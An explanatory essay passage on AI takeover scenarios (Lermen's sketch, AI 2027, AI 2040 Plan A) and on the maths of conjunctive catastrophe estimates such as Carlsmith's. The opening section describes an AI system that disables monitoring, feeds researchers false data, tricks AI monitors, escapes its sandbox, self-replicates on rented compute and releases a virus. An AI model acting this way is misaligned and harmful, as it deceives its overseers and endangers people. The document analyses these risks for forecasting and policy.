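In Lermen's sketch, nobody holds a vote because nobody knows there is anything to vote on. Researchers oversee a large swarm of agents through a few screens of summaries, which are so compressed that they give a false picture of how fast the system is improving. Alignment training has produced only a shallow imitation of good behaviour. The system turns out to be far more capable than its developers predicted.

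It then disables the monitoring and feeds the researchers false data. It might do this by tricking the AI monitors into ignoring their rules, by escaping its closed environment to edit the monitoring code, or by disguising its reasoning. The screens now understate capability growth and overstate alignment progress. Researchers have learned to trust the screens, so they see no reason to intervene.

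Next, the system gets money through cryptocurrency and rents outside computers to run copies of itself. It breaks into rival laboratories' data centres to slow them down. Finally, it secures its own power supply and releases a virus. Lermen notes that AI systems have already done the early steps separately, such as copying their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server in a controlled test. The later steps need abilities that no current system has. He presents the sketch as an illustration and gives no dates or probabilities.

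More review hours wouldn't help much here if reviewers used the same screens. Someone would have to compare the summaries with the original records, using tools that the agents can't alter. This would take much less work than reading everything, because even a small random sample would show that the summaries were wrong, as long as the records were still accurate. A way to cut power to the data centre without relying on the monitoring software would also help, but Lermen doesn't assume that the company has one.

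### Holding the pace back

AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that *AI 2040* aims to slow research, force companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

Plan A rests on a deal between the United States and China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, several shocks, such as the arrival of Claude Mythos, make the American government realise in the late 2020s that it has no control over AI while the race continues. Its analysts repeatedly insist that China would carry on if America slowed down alone. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and then spend a cautious decade on alignment. Life still changes quickly, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work.

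The countries also agree to let each other see all their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the two sides decide what to regulate. Openness could also help with checking, because a flaw that one company's staff and models overlook might be obvious to a rival's. OpenBrain's outside experts could not look at its work until the crisis.

Openness and delay don't reduce how much there is to read. If companies keep running as many agents on a model that has stopped improving, the agents still write far more than people can follow. But people then have years to study one kind of system, build tests for it and learn how it fails. In a forum discussion titled *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors relies on this extra time. He agrees that making AI systems wise enough to take over the hardest safety work may be very difficult, and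 hopes that many people will make progress on it during the long period with roughly human-level AI.

The plan's alignment roadmap defines a level of ability, Min-H, at which people could hand research over to AI systems. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a system at that level must be able to automate both AI research and continuing safety work. If safety requires conceptual research that is hard to verify, and AI systems are comparatively bad at it, a system good enough for the handover might already speed up AI research enormously. People would then be able to start an intelligence explosion well before they could check the systems it produced, and they would have to hold off until they could. That is possible under a verified treaty, but it would be very hard for a company with a rival two months behind.

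Openness also has a drawback, since everyone can use the discoveries they see. Critics worry that somebody will find a much more efficient way to train AI and get around the limits. To address this, the plan would steer companies towards making most of their gains from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. This is nearly the opposite of a software intelligence explosion, and it ties progress to chips, which inspectors can count.

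### Is the story too fast?

*AI 2027* assumes that bottlenecks limit how much automated research speeds up, though a common objection is that they would prevent so large a speedup. In the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 15 million researchers working at human speed by September 2027, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast because the company is short of chips for experiments. In June, a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress makes overall progress only five times as fast, because the supply of chips grows at its usual rate.

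The disagreement is over how much the bottleneck limits the speed of research. AI 2027 estimates that getting from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence would take people alone about 114 years, but in its story this takes four months, from August to December 2027. Under Davidson's ceiling of about a 30-fold speedup, it would take almost four years, though the ceiling doesn't apply exactly because OpenBrain's stock of chips grows.

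That would leave far more time to respond, and the race with DeepCent might look quite different by the end. But it wouldn't change what happens in March and April, when research is four times as fast and people can no longer read Agent-3's reasoning. Bottlenecks are a good objection to the story's speed, but a weaker one to its account of people losing their understanding of the AI.

Another objection is that many companies will release models every few months, so each will differ only a little from the last. Developers would see problems in a weaker model before they built a dangerous one, and each model might be better aligned than the one before. In the original scenario, OpenBrain goes from Agent-3 to Agent-4 in about six months and keeps both from the public. The follow-up scenario reflects part of this objection by giving OpenBrain close rivals. But more rivals might also make a slowdown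 less likely, as in the race model, so they could improve or worsen safety.

The writers have responded mainly by stating their uncertainty and revising their dates. They said from the start that events in 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower. They later added notes explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they made their median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, and in December they replaced a graph after finding that they had drawn its main curve incorrectly. They have since moved their forecasts earlier again, after METR's study of Anthropic.

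These revisions concern dates, and a scenario can be useful even if its dates are wrong. Writing one requires specifying who decides what, and on what evidence, which reveals gaps that a general argument can hide. A scenario doesn't show how likely its events are. If a story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. The disaster at its end could be more likely than that, because other routes could also lead to it.

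### How the story compares with events

In the story, OpenBrain's research is 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and about twice as fast just before Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. A rough estimate based on METR's November study is that software progress at Anthropic is 2.6 times as fast, which suggests that the real pace is close to the story's or slightly ahead.

So far, the race has been closer than in the story. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it from the beginning, whereas the AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

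The writers expected neuralese, reasoning that a model doesn't write out as text, by about April 2027. GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning this way, which makes it an early and partial version of what the story describes.

In the story, people can monitor only a small minority of the agents' output by April 2027. Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that the company had reached that point by August 2026.

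## How much does a shared cause change the probability of catastrophe?

Forecasters can make a conjunctive estimate of the chance of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the premises that must all hold. If automating AI research makes several premises more likely at once, some of these estimates are too low, but others need no correction.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most detailed estimates of this kind. It estimates how likely certain AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, roughly an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could go. These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and make plans based on an accurate understanding of how power works.

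| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all the premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
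| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, such as $1 trillion or more | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable. His low and high guesses for the premises gave products ranging from about 1% to about 40%.

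Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. His 40% for the fifth premise is not the chance, seen from 2021, that AI systems will take power from humanity. It is the chance that they will do so in a world where misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. The rule behind this is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true)

This rule holds however closely A and B are linked. If heavy automation caused the trillion-dollar failure, it is probably also making the next failure harder to correct, and the 40% should already account for that. A shared cause therefore gives no reason to adjust Carlsmith's product, as long as he considered carefully what each "if" implies.

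The correction applies to a forecaster who separately estimates the probabilities of a fast takeoff, a misaligned system and a failed human response, and then multiplies them.

Carlsmith has no premise about speed, because he thinks serious risk doesn't require a fast takeoff. But he names rapid progress as one way correction could fail, and gives increasingly automated AI development as one possible cause. Rapid progress would leave less time to learn from failures, cause more social upheaval, and turn a lead of a few months into a larger advantage in ability. In his argument, automation therefore matters mostly through the fourth and fifth premises.

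### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 40% chance that companies automate their research heavily and review little of it. The three premises of the sudden-takeover argument are more likely if they do:

| Premise | With heavy automation and little review | Otherwise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Misaligned system | 50% | 20% | 32% |
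| Failed response | 70% | 30% | 46% |

The last column is a weighted average. For fast takeoff, it is (40% × 60%) + (60% × 10%) = 30%. The premises are independent within each of the two cases.

Multiplying the overall probabilities gives a 9.6% chance that the first two premises both hold, and a 4.4% chance that all three do. Both figures are too low. The first two hold together 30% of the time with heavy automation (60% × 50%) and 2% of the time otherwise, for a weighted average of 13.2%. All three hold together 21% of the time with heavy automation and 0.6% of the time otherwise, for a weighted average of 8.8%, twice the figure from multiplying.

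A forecaster who uses conditional probabilities gets the right answer without mentioning automation. In the example, a fast takeoff raises the probability of heavy automation from 40% to 80%, so the chance of misalignment given a fast takeoff is 44% instead of 32%. Given both a fast takeoff and misalignment, heavy automation is 91% likely and the chance of a failed response is 66%. Multiplying 30%, 44% and 66% gives about 8.8%, as before.

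### How large can the correction be?

For two premises, the amount missing from the simple product is:

h × (1 − h) × (gap for the first premise) × (gap for the second premise)

Here h is the probability of the shared cause, and a gap is how many percentage points the cause adds to a premise's probability. In the example, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, which is the difference between 9.6% and 13.2%.

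Because the formula multiplies the gaps, halving them removes about three-quarters of the correction. If automation shifted each premise by half as much, and the overall probabilities stayed the same, the chance that all three hold would be 5.5%. A modest link therefore barely changes the estimate.

The correction also grows with the number of linked premises. The joint probability is 1.4 times the product of the separate probabilities for two premises and 2.0 times for three. A fourth premise with the same probabilities as the failed response would make it 2.9 times. If automation affected only speed and the response, and left the chance of misalignment at 32% either way, the probability of all three would be 6.0% rather than 8.8%. The 6.0% figure may better describe a single AI model, while the 8.8% figure is closer over several generations, because flaws can pass from one to the next.

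No link can push the total above 30%, because three premises can't all hold more often than the least likely of them. The premises might also never hold together, so the three overall probabilities alone are compatible with any answer from 0 to 30%. Correcting for a shared cause matters less for a pessimist. If someone thought each premise was 90% likely, the simple product would be 73%, and no link could raise it above 90%.

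Problems that share a cause tend to occur together, which also makes it more likely that none of them occur. In the example, linking the three premises doubles the chance that all of them hold but lowers the chance that at least one holds from 74% to 67%.

### Learning that automation is coming

Evidence that companies will automate heavily and review little raises the probability of each premise. If we learn only that the premises share this cause, the probability that they are all true changes even without new evidence about any one of them. The next table keeps the probabilities for the two cases fixed and varies only the chance of heavy automation with little review.

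| Chance of heavy automation with little review | Product of the overall probabilities | Correct chance that all three hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 13.6% | 16.9% |
| 100% | 21% | 21% |

The product is correct in the first and last rows, because a cause that is certainly present or certainly absent can't make the premises vary together. In the rows between, the correct answer is at most about 2.4 times the product, while the risk rises 35-fold from the first row to the last. With these numbers, the probability that companies stop reviewing their research matters far more than whether a forecaster accounts for the correlation.

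A forecaster can also count the shared cause twice. If she already knows how much code AI systems write, she may have raised her probabilities for all three premises for that reason. If she is now almost sure that automation will be heavy and review light, the shared cause adds little further correlation between the premises, and doubling the product of their probabilities would overstate the risk.

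### If automation improves checking

Suppose automation instead helps people find and correct misaligned systems. A fast takeoff is still 60% likely with heavy automation and 10% likely otherwise. But the chance of a misaligned system is now 20% with heavy automation and 40% without it, and the chance of a failed response is 25% with it and 60% without it. The overall probabilities are still 30%, 32% and 46%, so a forecaster who multiplies them gets 4.4% again.

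Fast takeoffs now happen mostly in the worlds with the best checking, so the correct answer is 2.6% and the simple product is two-thirds too high. The table compares the versions, which all have the same overall probabilities.

| Version | Fast takeoff and misaligned system | All three premises |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Automation weakens checking | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| The same link at half strength | 10.5% | 5.5% |
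| Automation affects only speed and the response | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Automation improves checking | 7.2% | 2.6% |

Learning that heavy automation is coming also has little effect in the last version. The chance that all three premises are true is 3.0% with heavy automation and 2.4% without it, because better checking almost cancels the added danger from a faster takeoff.

A forecaster who thinks automation is equally likely to help or harm checking should average 2.6% and 8.8%, which gives 5.7%. This is higher than the simple product of 4.4% because the harmful version adds more to the risk than the helpful one removes. With these numbers, the simple product would be right only for someone who gave the harmful version a probability of about 29%.

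### Do many stages make the answer too low?

Some critics think the method produces answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), suspected that Silver judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he seemed at the start, rather than as someone who had already won the earlier ones.

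Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each stage a probability of around 50%, which pushes the answer for n stages towards 1 in 2^n. Three stages give 12.5% and six give about 1.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided the argument.

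Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of a three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated all six premises, he got 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he had made the same mistake. This suggests that the number of stages matters, but its effect on his answer was small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith, which was mainly about how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to warnings.

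Carlsmith anticipated part of the objection. He warns in his report that people may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true and so underestimate how correlated the premises are. In the invented example, a forecaster who moved only halfway from the overall probabilities to the conditional ones would get 6.4% instead of the correct 8.8%.

He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This match is weak evidence against the criticism, because he deliberately made his versions agree.

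Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid because the rule for doing so is a theorem. Errors come from failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones, from avoiding probabilities near 0 or 100%, or from treating a stage as necessary when there is another route to the same outcome. Using fewer stages can also mislead. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires.

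Some claims do need many unlikely things to happen, and a forecaster should multiply the probabilities of those things. His example in the exchange with Soares was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises. Multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. The gap need not come from neglected correlations, because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Still, the method of combining the answers can change an estimate fivefold. The much larger difference between 1% and Soares's 77% comes from different answers about the premises.

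As a remedy, Soares proposed writing the case for survival as a conjunction too. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, so the result depends mainly on how confident someone is that each is necessary.

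Carlsmith's own remedy is closer to the shared-cause argument. He wrote that if something drives several premises at once, a good version of the argument makes it a separate premise. His candidates were a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in society's response, and whether Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. The last links only people's beliefs about the premises, since evidence that Yudkowsky was right about takeoff would be a reason to trust him about alignment even if takeoff and alignment didn't affect each other.

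Heavy automation with little review could be another such factor, earlier in the causal chain than takeoff speed. If it has a 40% chance of being present, and the risk of catastrophe is 21% with it and 0.6% without it, the total risk is 40% of 21% plus 60% of 0.6%, or about 8.8%. The second term is needed because catastrophe can also happen without the shared cause.

Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of alignment is linked to how well society responds. The shared cause doesn't require such a link. A company could automate work on a hard problem or an easy one, and in either case its staff could lose track of whether they had solved it.

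### Drawing the dependencies

Forecasters can also draw the links and put numbers on them with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain event and each arrow shows that one event changes the probability of another. Each box has a table that gives the event's probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it.

The invented example is a network with an arrow from automation to each of three premises. It needs seven probabilities, one for automation and two for each premise (with and without automation), compared with three for a simple product. Describing all four yes-or-no events without assuming which are linked would need 15.

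The network can include the direct effect of speed on checking, which the earlier calculation left out. Suppose that with heavy automation, the response fails 80% of the time in a fast takeoff and 55% of the time otherwise. Without heavy automation, the figures are 48% and 28%. The failure rate still averages 70% with heavy automation and 30% without it, but the chance that all three premises hold rises from 8.8% to 10.2%. Including this effect requires the forecaster to guess two more probabilities.

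A network also gives an estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose a rule restored enough review that the response failed only 30% of the time, even with heavy automation. In the network without the direct effect, the chance that all three premises hold would fall from 8.8% to 4.0%, or 4.8 percentage points. A forecaster who multiplied the overall probabilities would get a fall from 4.4% to 2.9%, or 1.5 points, and would therefore underestimate the rule's benefit by about two thirds.

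The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) applies this approach to the wider debate. It builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The model links ways of building highly capable AI to self-improvement and sudden jumps in ability, and then to whether safety research helps and how people might lose control. Users can enter probability estimates in the software, so they could change an assumption about self-improvement and trace its effect. The project's *Modeling failure modes of high-level machine intelligence* describes the failures at the end of this chain as the model's main outputs.

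A network represents a shared cause better than a list of premises does, because one early event can affect several later ones. But if nobody draws an arrow from automation to the quality of checking, the software will treat them as unrelated. The project's summary describes a map of the arguments and a first implementation, but gives no estimate of the risk.

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a later project, uses Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo sampling, which draws values at random many times and counts the results. In the example, the simulation must first draw whether automation is heavy and then draw the three premises from the matching column. If it draws each premise separately from its overall probability, it will reproduce the mistaken 4.4% however many times it runs. Carlsmith sampled his premises from ranges of probabilities and noted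 that this missed some of the correlations.

### How much does takeoff speed change the risk?

Published estimates rarely quantify how much a fast takeoff raises the chance that AI takes control. Carlsmith's report gives reasons why speed matters but no figure. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith asked how the odds would change if takeoff were slower, but the published summary of Soares's answer gives no numbers.

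As an illustration, if a fast takeoff raised the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise from 65% to 80% and of his fifth from 40% to 60%, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 5.1% to 9.5%. His original figures are averages over fast and slow takeoffs, so the probability for a slow takeoff would have to be below 5.1%.

A shared cause would make expert estimates of the risk in each kind of takeoff a misleading guide to the effect of speed. In the first version of the invented example, a system is misaligned and the response fails in 29% of fast takeoffs and 13% of slower ones, although speed has no effect of its own. The difference arises entirely because fast takeoffs happen mostly at companies that have automated heavily and reviewed little.

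In the example, a speed limit would not reduce the chance of an uncorrected misaligned system, although someone might infer from those two figures that it would cut that chance by more than half. The companies would go on reviewing as little as before. In reality, a speed limit would probably help somewhat, because slower progress would give people some extra time to check. To find out how much, the survey would have to compare fast and slow takeoffs at companies that review their research equally carefully.
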